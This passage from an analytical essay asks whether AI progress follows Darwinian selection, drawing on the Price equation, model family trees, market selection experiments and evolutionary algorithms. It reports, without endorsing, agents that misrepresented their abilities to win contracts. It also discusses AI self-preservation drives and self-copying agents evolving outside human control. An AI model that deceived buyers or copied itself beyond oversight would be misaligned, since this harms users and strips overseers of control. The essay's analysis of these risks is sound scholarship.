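Here z is any measurable trait of a parent, such as a model's test score, and w is the parent's number of descendants. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average over all parents of (w − mean w) × (z − mean z). It measures selection, and it is positive if parents with higher scores tend to have more descendants. In the last term, the change in z is the average score of a parent's descendants minus the parent's own score. E means the average over parents, and multiplying by w gives more weight to parents with many descendants. This term measures what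 happened during copying, which biologists call transmission.

Take three invented model families, each starting with one model.

| Family | Parent's score (z) | Descendants (w) | Descendants' average score | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 46 | +6 |
| B | 55 | 2 | 58 | +3 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 68 | −2 |

The parents average 55 points and two descendants each. The six descendants average 61 points, so the mean score has risen by 6.

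The covariance is [(−1 × −15) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 15)] / 3 = 10. The transmission term is [(1 × 6) + (2 × 3) + (3 × −2)] / 3 = 2. Dividing both by the mean number of descendants, 2, gives 5 points from selection and 1 point from changes during copying. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the best family's test scores, perhaps because its developers cared about something the test does not measure. That family still raised the average because it had the most descendants.

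If every copy had been exact, only the 5 points from selection would remain. With the same numbers of descendants in later rounds, the average would reach about 68 after five rounds and then slowly approach 70, the score of the best original model. It could never pass 70, because selection alone can only make existing designs more common. Lo and Zhao's Darwinian case, in which inherited behaviour is fixed, works like this. In their Lamarckian case, learning changes what parents pass on, so the second term can keep raising the average.

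The split between the two terms depends on the unit, so the first term can't simply be read as the contribution of competition and the second as that of engineers. As *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains, each parent in the calculation stands for the entity on which selection acts, so whoever chooses the entities also decides what counts as selection. For example, the developers of family B might make ten candidates for each release, with the candidates averaging 55 points like their parent, and publish only the best, which scored 58. Someone who counts only published models will see a gain of 3 points during copying. Someone who counts all the candidates will find that copying left the average unchanged and that selection inside the company produced the whole gain. Public records of released models therefore can't show how much of an improvement came from understanding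 and how much from unseen trial and error, and this is the difference between the strong claim and the weak one.

*Price's equation made clear* stresses that the equation is a mathematical identity and does not predict anything. It is true of any set of parents and descendants, including sets where the trait had no effect. The covariance would still be 10 if Family C had the most descendants only because a famous company released it.

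The usual form of the Price equation also assumes that every descendant has exactly one parent. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* sets out to relax this assumption. One could credit each parent of a merged model with a share of it, but somebody would have to choose the shares. For a training method assembled from many papers, any choice would be close to arbitrary.

### Family trees of nearly two million models

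Developers publish models on the website Hugging Face and often record which earlier model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to reconstruct family trees among 1.86 million models. In one of the smaller trees, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had children, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. A few lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

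Laufer and colleagues measured how alike two models were by comparing the short text records that Hugging Face keeps for each model, which list details such as its task, licence, languages and software library. They counted the terms in each record, weighted rare terms more heavily than common ones, and calculated how closely the two sets of counts matched. They treated these records as the models' DNA but did not compare the models' weights. Five other measures, some of them based on the models' documentation, gave broadly similar results. This part of the study used only fine-tunes. It excluded adapters and quantized copies because they seldom have descendants, and merges, which are much rarer, so that every model had a single parent.

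Models from the same family had much more in common than models picked at random, which supports premise 2. Surprisingly, siblings, meaning two models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose every fine-tune changes 15 of its parent's 100 traits. If each developer picks the 15 at random, a child will share 85 traits with its parent but only about 72 with a sibling. If all the developers make the same 15 changes, the siblings will be identical but will still share only 85 traits with their parent. So the developers must have made many of the same changes, and the variation was at least partly directed.

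Siblings may resemble each other partly because software writes their documentation. About 30% of derivative models have documentation containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", apparently because fine-tuning programs write it. Standard entries from the same program would make siblings look alike even if their weights had little in common.

Individual traits changed often and mostly in one direction:

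- **Licences** differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 cases. They tended to move from companies' own restrictive licences towards permissive ones and "copyleft" ones, which let people share the work but attach conditions to what they build from it. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires developers to pass its terms on. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. Some of these changes may have broken the original terms.
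- **Languages** narrowed. Base models often supported many languages, while their descendants tended to list one or a few, usually including English.
- **Documentation** got shorter, with a parent's page on average about twice as long as its child's.
- **Tasks** differed in 23% of cases, and 95% of the changes followed a single order, roughly from extracting features of raw data, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning.

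Laufer and colleagues suggest that these drifts reflect pressures from the market or from developers' habits, such as demand for English-language products. That may be right, but in Price's terms a difference between parent and child is part of transmission. Selection would appear as a difference in the number of descendants, for instance if permissively licensed models had more fine-tunes than other models with similar abilities. The documentation may be shorter simply because a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model has less to explain than the company that trained it.

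For open models, the study is good evidence of variation and of heredity with frequent, directed changes. Its evidence of competition is weaker, partly because unpopular models can stay on the site indefinitely. The study also leaves out closed models and relationships that nobody recorded. For example, two sizes of the same company's model count as unrelated even if the company trained them by nearly the same method. And since licences and language tags don't measure ability, we can't tell from these drifts whether the lineages were getting closer to advanced AI.

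### How Darwinian the process is

Directed changes do not break Lewontin's conditions, which leave open where the variants come from and who or what selects among them. But a process can satisfy the conditions and still work very differently from biological evolution. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith therefore treated natural selection as a matter of degree. He placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, including:

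- how accurately parents' traits are copied;
- how far reproduction is the job of specialised parts, such as eggs and sperm;
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning the map from each possible design to its success, in which neighbouring designs differ by one small change;
- how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics and not on luck or circumstances.

Clear cases of evolution by natural selection have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and a fairly smooth fitness landscape, meaning that small changes in traits usually cause only small changes in fitness. Marginal cases lack one or more of these features. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but have no source of new variation.

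Boudry and Friederich place AI development well away from the paradigm cases for three reasons. First, developers borrow ideas across lineages, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. (Bacteria, however, often pick up genes from unrelated neighbours.) Second, engineers can replace a whole design at once. Third, and most important in their view, intelligent people direct the process from the top down, both by proposing changes whose effects they can partly predict and by deciding which results to keep. They think deciding what to keep matters more, because a breeder who chooses among random variants still decides what the variants are selected for. This is the basis of their domestication argument, that AI systems bred by people need not become selfish.

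Whether to call such a process natural selection is, as they say, a question about words. But the name matters when someone uses it to predict what the process will produce. Showing that AI meets Lewontin's conditions does not show that it will have the other features of evolution in the wild.

A process can be less Darwinian and just as effective. A laboratory that copies a rival's discovery within weeks departs from the biological pattern, but it improves faster than it would by waiting for the same discovery to arise in its own line of designs. The weak claim is compatible with all of Boudry and Friederich's points. The strong claim is harder to defend, because it requires selection to produce the improvements that they attribute to engineers' foresight.

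The best defence of comparing AI development to evolution is that engineers direct much less than they appear to. They choose the training method and the tests, but they seldom know how the resulting network works. Boudry and Friederich accept this and compare AI developers to breeders before genetics, who knew that traits ran in families but did not know why. Still, those breeders knew which traits they wanted, and they started with animals that natural selection had already produced. AI developers have no such starting point, so they need to understand at least how to make a network learn.

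### Drexler's objection

Drexler, who extended the evolutionary account to technology in 1986, has since warned against applying it to AI systems. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he argues that selection in machine learning acts on weights, architectures, training procedures and datasets, not on whole systems that have to survive.

Every organism alive today descends from ancestors that all lived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation came first and mental abilities evolved to serve it. Developers train AI models to perform tasks rather than to survive, and can switch a model off, store it or restart it whenever they like. It may also be unclear what counts as an individual, since one application can call on dozens of models for a few moments each. Drexler concludes that organism-like drives to survive do not arise by default, though he accepts that training on human writing, or some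 design choices, could produce similar behaviour.

He also describes two differences in how information accumulates. An organism that dies young affects later generations only by leaving no descendants, whereas a network performing badly halfway through training still provides the information needed for its next adjustment. Engineers can also combine inventions from separate lineages, while bats could not inherit the wings of birds.

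Some of this depends on using "selection" loosely. Adjusting a model's parameters is training, not competitive selection. Architectures and training procedures do compete, but people can judge a training procedure only by training a model with it and seeing how the model performs. In biology, selection likewise acts on genes through the organisms that carry them. Selecting a method and selecting a whole system can therefore be the same event described at two levels.

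Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) support this point in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems "phenotypically", by how the whole system behaves and not by inspecting its parts. If so, developers will choose whole systems, and traits that the tests miss can come along with the ones they wanted. Drexler himself says that people choose systems for their usefulness, and compares this to breeding domestic animals.

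The other half of his objection still holds. Choosing whole systems for their usefulness is different from leaving them to keep themselves running, and a model can have millions of copies without doing anything to obtain them. There could be exceptions. If users grew so attached to a chatbot that its maker kept it running to avoid their complaints, the traits that endeared it to them would have helped it persist, although nobody trained it to persist. This is closer to Drexler's own worry, about systems that become very good at pleasing people in harmful ways, than to an animal's struggle for existence.

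His argument is mainly about what AI systems will want, and it leaves open whether competition can make them more capable. It does support the weak claim, because engineers can learn from failed attempts and ideas pass freely between lineages. Both are reasons to expect engineers to progress faster than natural selection did.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Drexler's comparison with domestic animals assumes that people control the breeding. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI evolution by whether people have this control. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems are copied. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment without that control, and selection follows from which ones spread. Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), matches this to his own distinction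 between domestication and blind evolution, but he and Müller's group disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is.

A breeder scenario requires people to control both the criteria and the copying, but they could control one without the other. If a company gives an AI agent a goal and lets it start as many copies of itself as it needs, people have set the criteria but the agent controls the copying. On Hugging Face, people control the copying because a person decides to make each fine-tune, but no one chose the criteria that shape the collection as a whole. Thousands of developers with different purposes produced the drift towards English without having to agree on it.

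In an ecosystem scenario, programs that only make identical copies of themselves would not evolve, because selection requires variation. A self-copying agent that could also fine-tune its copies or rewrite their prompts would meet Lewontin's conditions, provided that the copies passed these changes on and the changes affected how well the copies spread.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model because, even if the model cannot evolve by itself, the software that runs it may be able to copy it, change it and keep the versions that do best.

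## How a market selects among AI systems

According to premise 3, competition keeps the better designs and removes the worse ones. Most AI systems compete in markets, so whether the premise is true depends on what buyers can observe and what they pay for.

### Success without foresight

Economists faced a similar question about firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market can select successful firms whatever their managers intend. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap, so managers cannot know which action will bring the most profit, though textbooks assumed that firms choose it. A firm can survive without finding that action, because the market eliminates only firms that make losses. It can make a profit just by being better than its actual rivals, as the fastest runner wins a race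 even if everybody is loafing.

In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic does too, although no traveller has changed course.

This example illustrates premise 3 without relying on anyone's understanding, but the roads already existed when the travellers set out. Alchian distinguished the chance that somebody tries an action from the chance that it succeeds once tried, and a market directly affects only the second. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that mainstream economists came to value Alchian's article as a defence of assuming that firms maximise profits. His argument supports only the weaker claim that the survivors will be the better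 firms among those that happened to exist.

Some survivors will also just be lucky. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian estimated that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years. So we need to know how many firms started before we can treat one firm's long success as evidence of skill.

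Managers try to improve their firms by copying successful ones and by experimenting. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He doubted that experiment would lead a firm to the best possible position. A short-sighted grasshopper that only climbs can reach the top of one rock in a pile, which is a local optimum, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the pile. Investors can sometimes cover a firm's losses while it moves to a better position, as they did for years with OpenAI, but the firm's survival then depends on their expectations rather than on profits.

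The economist Edith Penrose objected in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained, whereas they make sense as deliberate attempts to do something. Levallois (2011) found in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?* that Penrose also suspected these analogies of a conservative bias, like that of social Darwinism. Her main objection, which concerns where new designs come from, counts against the strong claim but not the weak one, because a market can select among deliberate inventions as easily as among accidents.

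Another economist, Sidney Winter, asked what successful firms pass on. If a firm does well by luck, its managers and rivals may not know which practices to repeat or copy. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson answered that firms work through routines, which are ways of doing things that last from year to year. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) compares routines to genes because they store a firm's working knowledge, but adds that they operate within rules that people have designed. An AI company's routines might include how it filters training data and how it decides that a model is ready for release. If the company grows, all its routines, including any that do no good, are used in more of the industry's work, even if nobody knows which ones helped.

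### How fast a better design spreads

Let p be the better design's share of all use, and suppose that in each period its use grows by a factor of 1 + s relative to its rival's. The ratio of the two shares, p/(1 − p), then grows by the same factor. It is 1/99 when the better design has 1% of the market and 1 when it has half, so the number of periods in between is

t = ln 99 / ln(1 + s).

| Relative advantage per period (s) | Periods from 1% to 50% | Periods from 1% to 99% |
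|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 924 |
| 10% | 48 | 96 |
| 50% | 11 | 23 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 |

If a period is a month, a design with a 10% advantage takes four years to win half the market. Both designs would probably be obsolete by then.

The advantage s is a difference in growth, which need not match a difference in quality. A model that scores 10% higher on tests gains no growth advantage if users don't notice the improvement, and a weaker model can spread faster because it is cheaper.

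The formula also leaves out luck, which matters while a design is rare. Suppose each user of the new design leads to a random number of users in the next period (following a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s), while the rival's users only replace themselves. With a 10% advantage, a design that starts with one user dies out about 82% of the time, but one that starts with 20 users dies out only about 2% of the time. A better design therefore has a much better chance of surviving if it comes from a large company, which can start with more users, than if it comes from an unknown programmer.

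A large company can also switch all its chatbot's users to a new model on the same day, so the model doesn't have to spread gradually. The company selects the model using its own tests, and the market responds afterwards.

### An experiment with a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how payment rules affect the evolution of AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off, and differed only in their system prompts.

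Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. The accuracy market fined an agent 500 for each wrong answer, while the token market instead charged it one unit for each token it wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the experimenters replaced it with a new one. The new agent's prompt was a variation on that of a parent drawn at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Sonnet wrote the variations too, but its instructions contained nothing about payment or accuracy.

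A neutral control had no money. In each round the experimenters removed two agents at random and chose the parents of their replacements at random. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, with the same sets of problems.

The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan for their market. Most started out unprofitable. At 37% accuracy, an agent in the accuracy market earns 100 units a round and pays an average of 315 in fines. It breaks even at 80% accuracy. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, about a third of what the first agents used.

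| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations, while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten token runs, but none of the control runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

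Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though it was an unpriced trait, meaning one that the market neither rewards nor punishes. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

The Price equation makes the mechanism precise. Suppose accuracy, z, depends on token use, x, roughly as z = a + bx, plus differences that have no connection with survival. Then

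Cov(w, z) = b × Cov(w, x).

The payment rule determines how strongly survival depends on token use, while b depends on how the model works. Unless b is zero, selection on the priced trait also changes the unpriced one. Here b was easy to predict because researchers already knew that written working helps. For a trait such as honesty, b may be unknown until after selection has taken place.

Selection may not explain all of the accuracy market's 57-point gain in accuracy. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection, perhaps because Sonnet tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. That rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests), but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out this mutation bias. The accuracy market finished 27 points above the control, which is less than half of its gain. However, the control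 replaced two agents a round and the accuracy market only 0.74 on average, so any bias had more chances to accumulate in the control. The token market provides stronger evidence of selection, because selection there had to overcome any bias towards longer prompts. Its agents used less than half as many tokens as the control's, and their accuracy finished 57 points lower.

The experiment used a single model, one type of problem and settings that the researchers had partly tuned in a pilot. They did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, as many real ones do. The agents never traded or communicated with one another. Because the weights stayed fixed, selection could only bring out arithmetic ability that Sonnet already had. The results are good evidence that a market can adapt AI systems without anyone understanding the changes, but they provide little evidence about whether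 it could produce new abilities.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The imaginary customers in the token market paid for wrong answers round after round. Real customers would leave if they could tell the answers were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues expect bad performance to matter less where people cannot or do not check the answers. Most AI services already have a reason to save tokens.

George Akerlof analysed the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his example. Suppose careful chatbots cost 10 cents per answer to run and give answers worth 12 cents to the buyer, while careless ones cost 4 cents and give answers worth 5. Both could make a profit if buyers could tell them apart. If they can't, and half the chatbots are of each kind, buyers will pay at most the average value, 8.5 cents. Companies selling careful chatbots lose money at that price and leave,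 after which buyers will pay only 5 cents. Competition has then removed the better design, even though buyers would have paid enough to cover its cost if they could have recognised it.

Akerlof's result depends on buyers learning nothing, and in many uses of AI they learn quickly. A programmer can test a model's code by running it. Someone who asks for medical or legal advice may find out only years later that it was wrong, or never. Competition should therefore improve coding more reliably than advice, unless companies find a trustworthy way to demonstrate the advice's quality.

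Sellers can also exploit buyers' ignorance. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and others in which AI agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Each agent changed itself, so this was not selection among a population, but it shows that a market can penalize honesty, not just fail to reward it, when buyers have to rely on what sellers tell them.

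### When a leaderboard does the selecting

Buyers who can't test models themselves often rely on public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor enters a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates scores from these votes so that a model with a lead of d points should win a vote with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 64% for a 100-point lead.

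Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 among 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of many scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions do differ, some of the winner's lead will be real, so private testing can help a developer and still mislead a buyer. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard did not have to be the one customers could use.

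Popular companies also received more of the Arena's data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together got 29.7%. In a controlled test, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this improvement might carry over to other uses, but the researchers concluded that companies were fitting their models to the Arena more than improving their general quality. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the same risk for the formats and subjects popular on the site.

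Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and Cohere's complaints about unequal treatment prompted the study. The team disclosed this and submitted their own private variants to measure the benefit. Their figures describe the Arena's practices only up to early 2025.

A distorted leaderboard still selects for quality if better models tend to score higher, but it does so less efficiently. Suppose half of the variance in scores reflects quality and the other half reflects luck and special preparation. Then a model that scores 20 points above average will, on average, be 10 points above average in quality. Quality's share of the variance can also shrink over time, because companies will put more effort into special preparation if raising scores that way costs less than improving the model.

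### Lock-in

Even well-informed buyers can settle on an inferior design if each buyer's best choice depends on what the others have chosen. W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers arrive in random order, and half prefer product A and half product B. Each product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

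Suppose a customer values their preferred product 10 units more than the other, and each existing user adds one unit to a product's value. Customers follow their own preferences until one product happens to lead by more than 10 users. From then on, even those who prefer the other product will choose the leader. With these numbers, this lock-in takes about 120 customers on average, and each product is equally likely to win. In other versions of the model, the market can lock in a product that would be worse for everyone in the long run than its rival.

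Increasing returns change the earlier calculation because the advantage s now depends on the share p. A simple version is s = q + k(2p − 1), where q is the new design's quality advantage and k is the strength of the pull towards the more popular design. If q is 10% and k is 20%, a new design with 1% of the market shrinks by almost 10% per period relative to its rival, despite being better. It grows only if something else, such as a large advertising budget, first lifts its share above 25%.

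The Arena's data may have created a small loop of this kind, since companies whose models appeared more often got more data to improve their scores. But programmers who reach several models through a common interface can often switch between them in minutes, which keeps k small. Lock-in may be more serious for things that all the leading companies share, such as a type of chip or network. If so, the companies could repeatedly overtake one another without anyone trying a better alternative.

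### Few companies but frequent changes of leader

The cost of training limits how many companies can compete to build the most advanced AI systems. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of Grok 4's estimated size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would then cost about $700 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. It finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built every model that has set a record on the index since GPT-4. With so few companies, customers cannot select against a fault that all of them share, and as in Alchian's race, the winner only has to beat the others.

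Yet the companies do seem to compete hard. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. In July 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 later leaders, which had stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days, reached by OpenAI's o1. A model would need a relative advantage of about 93% per week to go from 1% to 50% of the market in seven weeks, so most leaders lose the top position long before they could win the market user by user.

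The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times and described this as a sign of much fiercer competition. But many of the new leading models came from the company that was already ahead. A later table from Epoch AI also lists 17 record-setting models after GPT-4. In eight cases one OpenAI model replaced another, so the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. OpenAI held the lead for about four-fifths of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including seven months in a row in 2025.

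Some of those changes may not be real. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, and it revises old scores when it adds tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was first in its July count, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is ahead in the later table by less than one point, with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

The time before a company's customers could get similar performance elsewhere is better evidence of competitive pressure than changes in which company leads. Companies might take turns at the top simply because they all benefit from faster chips and published research but release their models at different times, so even a perfect record of those changes would not show how much competition speeds up the work. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months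 since January 2026. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a home computer were at most about a year behind, and inferred that companies would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving their models or offering better services around them.

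## Where new designs come from

A market can only select among designs that somebody has already made. Penrose complained that calling innovations "mutations" doesn't explain where they come from, and this is where the strong and weak claims differ most. In its purest form, the strong claim is that blind variation is enough, because selection will pick out the rare change that helps. Under the weak claim, people or programs direct the variation.

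The search for new designs can be more or less directed. An engineer whose ideas fail nine times out of ten still does far better than chance if a random change works only once in ten million tries.

### An evolutionary algorithm and gradient descent

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches for good designs by copying, changing and selecting them over and over. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used a simple version that keeps a fixed number of candidates. Each cycle has four steps:

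1. Remove the oldest candidate.
2. Pick a few of the others at random and compare their scores.
3. Copy the best of those few.
4. Change the copy at random, score it and add it to the population.

The algorithm removes the oldest candidate rather than the worst, so even a design that scored well by luck eventually drops out. Its line continues only if its copies also score well.

Suppose each candidate has two settings, a and b, and its error is (a − 3)² + (b − 4)². The algorithm can measure a candidate's error but doesn't use the formula. A candidate with a = 1 and b = 2 has an error of 8. One random change might produce a copy with a = 1.5 and b = 1.7, whose error is 7.54, and another might produce a copy with a = 0.6 and b = 2.4, whose error is 8.32. The first copy is more likely to leave descendants than the second.

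Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, keeps a single candidate and uses the formula to calculate how steeply the error changes with each setting. The slope is 2(a − 3) = −4 for a and 2(b − 4) = −4 for b. Both slopes are negative, so raising either setting slightly will reduce the error. Multiplying each slope by a small number, say 0.1, and subtracting the result from the setting gives a = 1.4 and b = 2.4, where the error is 5.12. This step is about as long as the random ones, but it reduces the error by 2.88, compared with 0.46 for the better random change.

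### Random steps in many dimensions

With two settings, random changes are a tolerable way to search. They become much worse as the number of settings grows.

A random step of length 1 in a space with n parameters has n components whose squares add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/n. If the first axis points in the direction in which the error falls fastest, the first component is the step's alignment with that direction, and its typical size is 1/√n. For small steps, the improvement is proportional to the alignment. Half of all random steps have a negative alignment and increase the error.

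| Parameters (n) | Typical alignment of a random step (1/√n) | Alignment of the best of 1,000 random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |

With 100 parameters, a typical random step in the right general direction produces a tenth as much improvement as the best step of the same length. With a billion parameters, it produces about 1/32,000 as much.

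Selecting among more variants helps little. In a large space, the best of 1,000 steps is only about three times as good as a typical one, because well-aligned steps are rare. With 100 parameters, about one random step in 20 million has an alignment of even 0.5. With a billion parameters, the odds are one in a number with about 62 million digits.

A better blind method would test many random directions and combine the results into one step. For n parameters, it would still need about n/4 tests to reach an alignment of 0.5, or 250 million tests for a billion parameters. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes in a neural network at once, using about twice the computation needed to make the predictions.

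Random steps are less of a handicap when most directions don't affect the error, because the steps can then be much longer without doing harm. This may be true of fine-tuning a model that already works well, but random steps are a less promising way to build one from scratch.

Gradient descent is limited too, because it needs slopes. An engineer can raise a weight by 0.001, but there is nothing halfway between an instruction to add and an instruction to multiply. Program code, network layouts and prompts mostly change in jumps, so people who automate the search for them have often used evolutionary algorithms. Until recently, they had no source of direction that works without slopes.

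### Recombination and learned improvements

Sexual reproduction lets animals combine useful mutations that arose in different ancestors. It works because both parents carry versions of the same genes in the same places, so a child can take each gene from either parent and still have a complete set.

Separately trained neural networks do not line up in this way. The neurons in a layer of 100 can be arranged in about 10^158 orders, and if their connections move with them, the network behaves the same in every one. Two networks may therefore do the same job with their neurons in different orders, and combining half the neurons from each will probably produce a network that cannot do it. Merging works best on models fine-tuned from the same parent, because their parts are still in the same places. Programs have a similar problem, since a block of code from one seldom makes sense in another. Real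 and colleagues tried a preliminary version of recombination in their algorithm and found it did not help.

People recombine designs by meaning, and rewrite the parts they borrow so that they fit together. A language model can do this too.

Biological variation isn't entirely random either. The Effective Altruism Forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* gives the example of bacteria with machinery for taking in DNA from other bacteria. That DNA has already worked in another cell, so it is more likely to be useful than a random copying error. But selection on earlier generations produced both the machinery and the DNA, without foresight.

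AI also differs from most organisms in passing on what it has learned. Lo and Zhao used a mathematical model to estimate how much this might speed up adaptation. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which pays off in any generation. A population grows fastest in the long run if the share choosing each action matches how often it pays off. If an action pays off with probability p and a share f of the population chooses it, the loss in growth per generation is

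p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose an action's chance of paying off rises from 40% to 60%. A lineage that keeps its old behaviour loses 0.081 on this measure, so a lineage with the right behaviour typically grows about 8% faster per generation. At the start, one individual in 10,000 has the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao counted the generations needed to eliminate 99% of the loss.

| Type of adaptation | What happens in each generation | Average number of generations |
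|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behaviour is fixed and the better lineage spreads | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning also closes 10% of the remaining gap, and offspring inherit the gain | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, the agent makes one variant of itself, which closes up to half the gap | 6.2 |

In the Darwinian population, most of the time passes while a rare lineage becomes common, since going from one in 10,000 to an equal share takes about 114 generations. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap in behaviour, so closing 90% of the gap eliminates 99% of the loss. Learners can do this without that delay, in 22 rounds that each close a tenth of the remaining gap. Slower learning would reduce this advantage, and if it closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, selection alone would have the higher long-run rate.

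These figures show how much direction helps, but not where it comes from. The model has no mutation, so the Darwinian population would never adapt if no individual started with the right behaviour. The other two populations always move towards the right answer because Lo and Zhao assumed that learning and search do. A real system that proposes changes at random would not be guaranteed to do so.

Once the direction is given, extra selection helps only a little. Making ten variants per generation and keeping the best reduces the average number of generations needed from 6.2 to 3.9. If the evaluator is set to the wrong target, the agent approaches it just as fast as it would the right one, and making more variants gets it there sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but only if some lineage still has the right behaviour, and the correction is slow if the two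 targets are close together.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from nothing

AutoML-Zero is the closest thing to a direct test of blind variation in AI. Real and colleagues at Google tested whether an evolutionary algorithm could invent machine learning from basic mathematics. Each candidate program had three functions, all empty at the start: one to set up its variables, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. Mutations added or removed an instruction, changed one detail of an instruction, or replaced a whole function with random instructions. The researchers provided 65 operations of roughly high-school level and left out anything specific to machine learning, including derivatives.

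Even when the researchers simplified the search for programs that learn to fit a straight line, only about one random program in ten million did better than the standard method. Evolution found these better programs five times more efficiently than random sampling, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. When restricted to the operations that a small neural network needs, evolution produced a two-layer network and the backpropagation code to train it.

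In the main experiment, the researchers used the full menu to search for programs that could distinguish two kinds of object in tiny photographs. They ran 10,000 processes for five days, equivalent to about 137 years on one processor. Each processor could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so a run at full speed would have covered roughly 10 to 40 trillion candidates. The best evolved program classified 84.1% of new pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a simple linear method. The researchers had used as much computation to tune these two alternatives as to evolve the winner.

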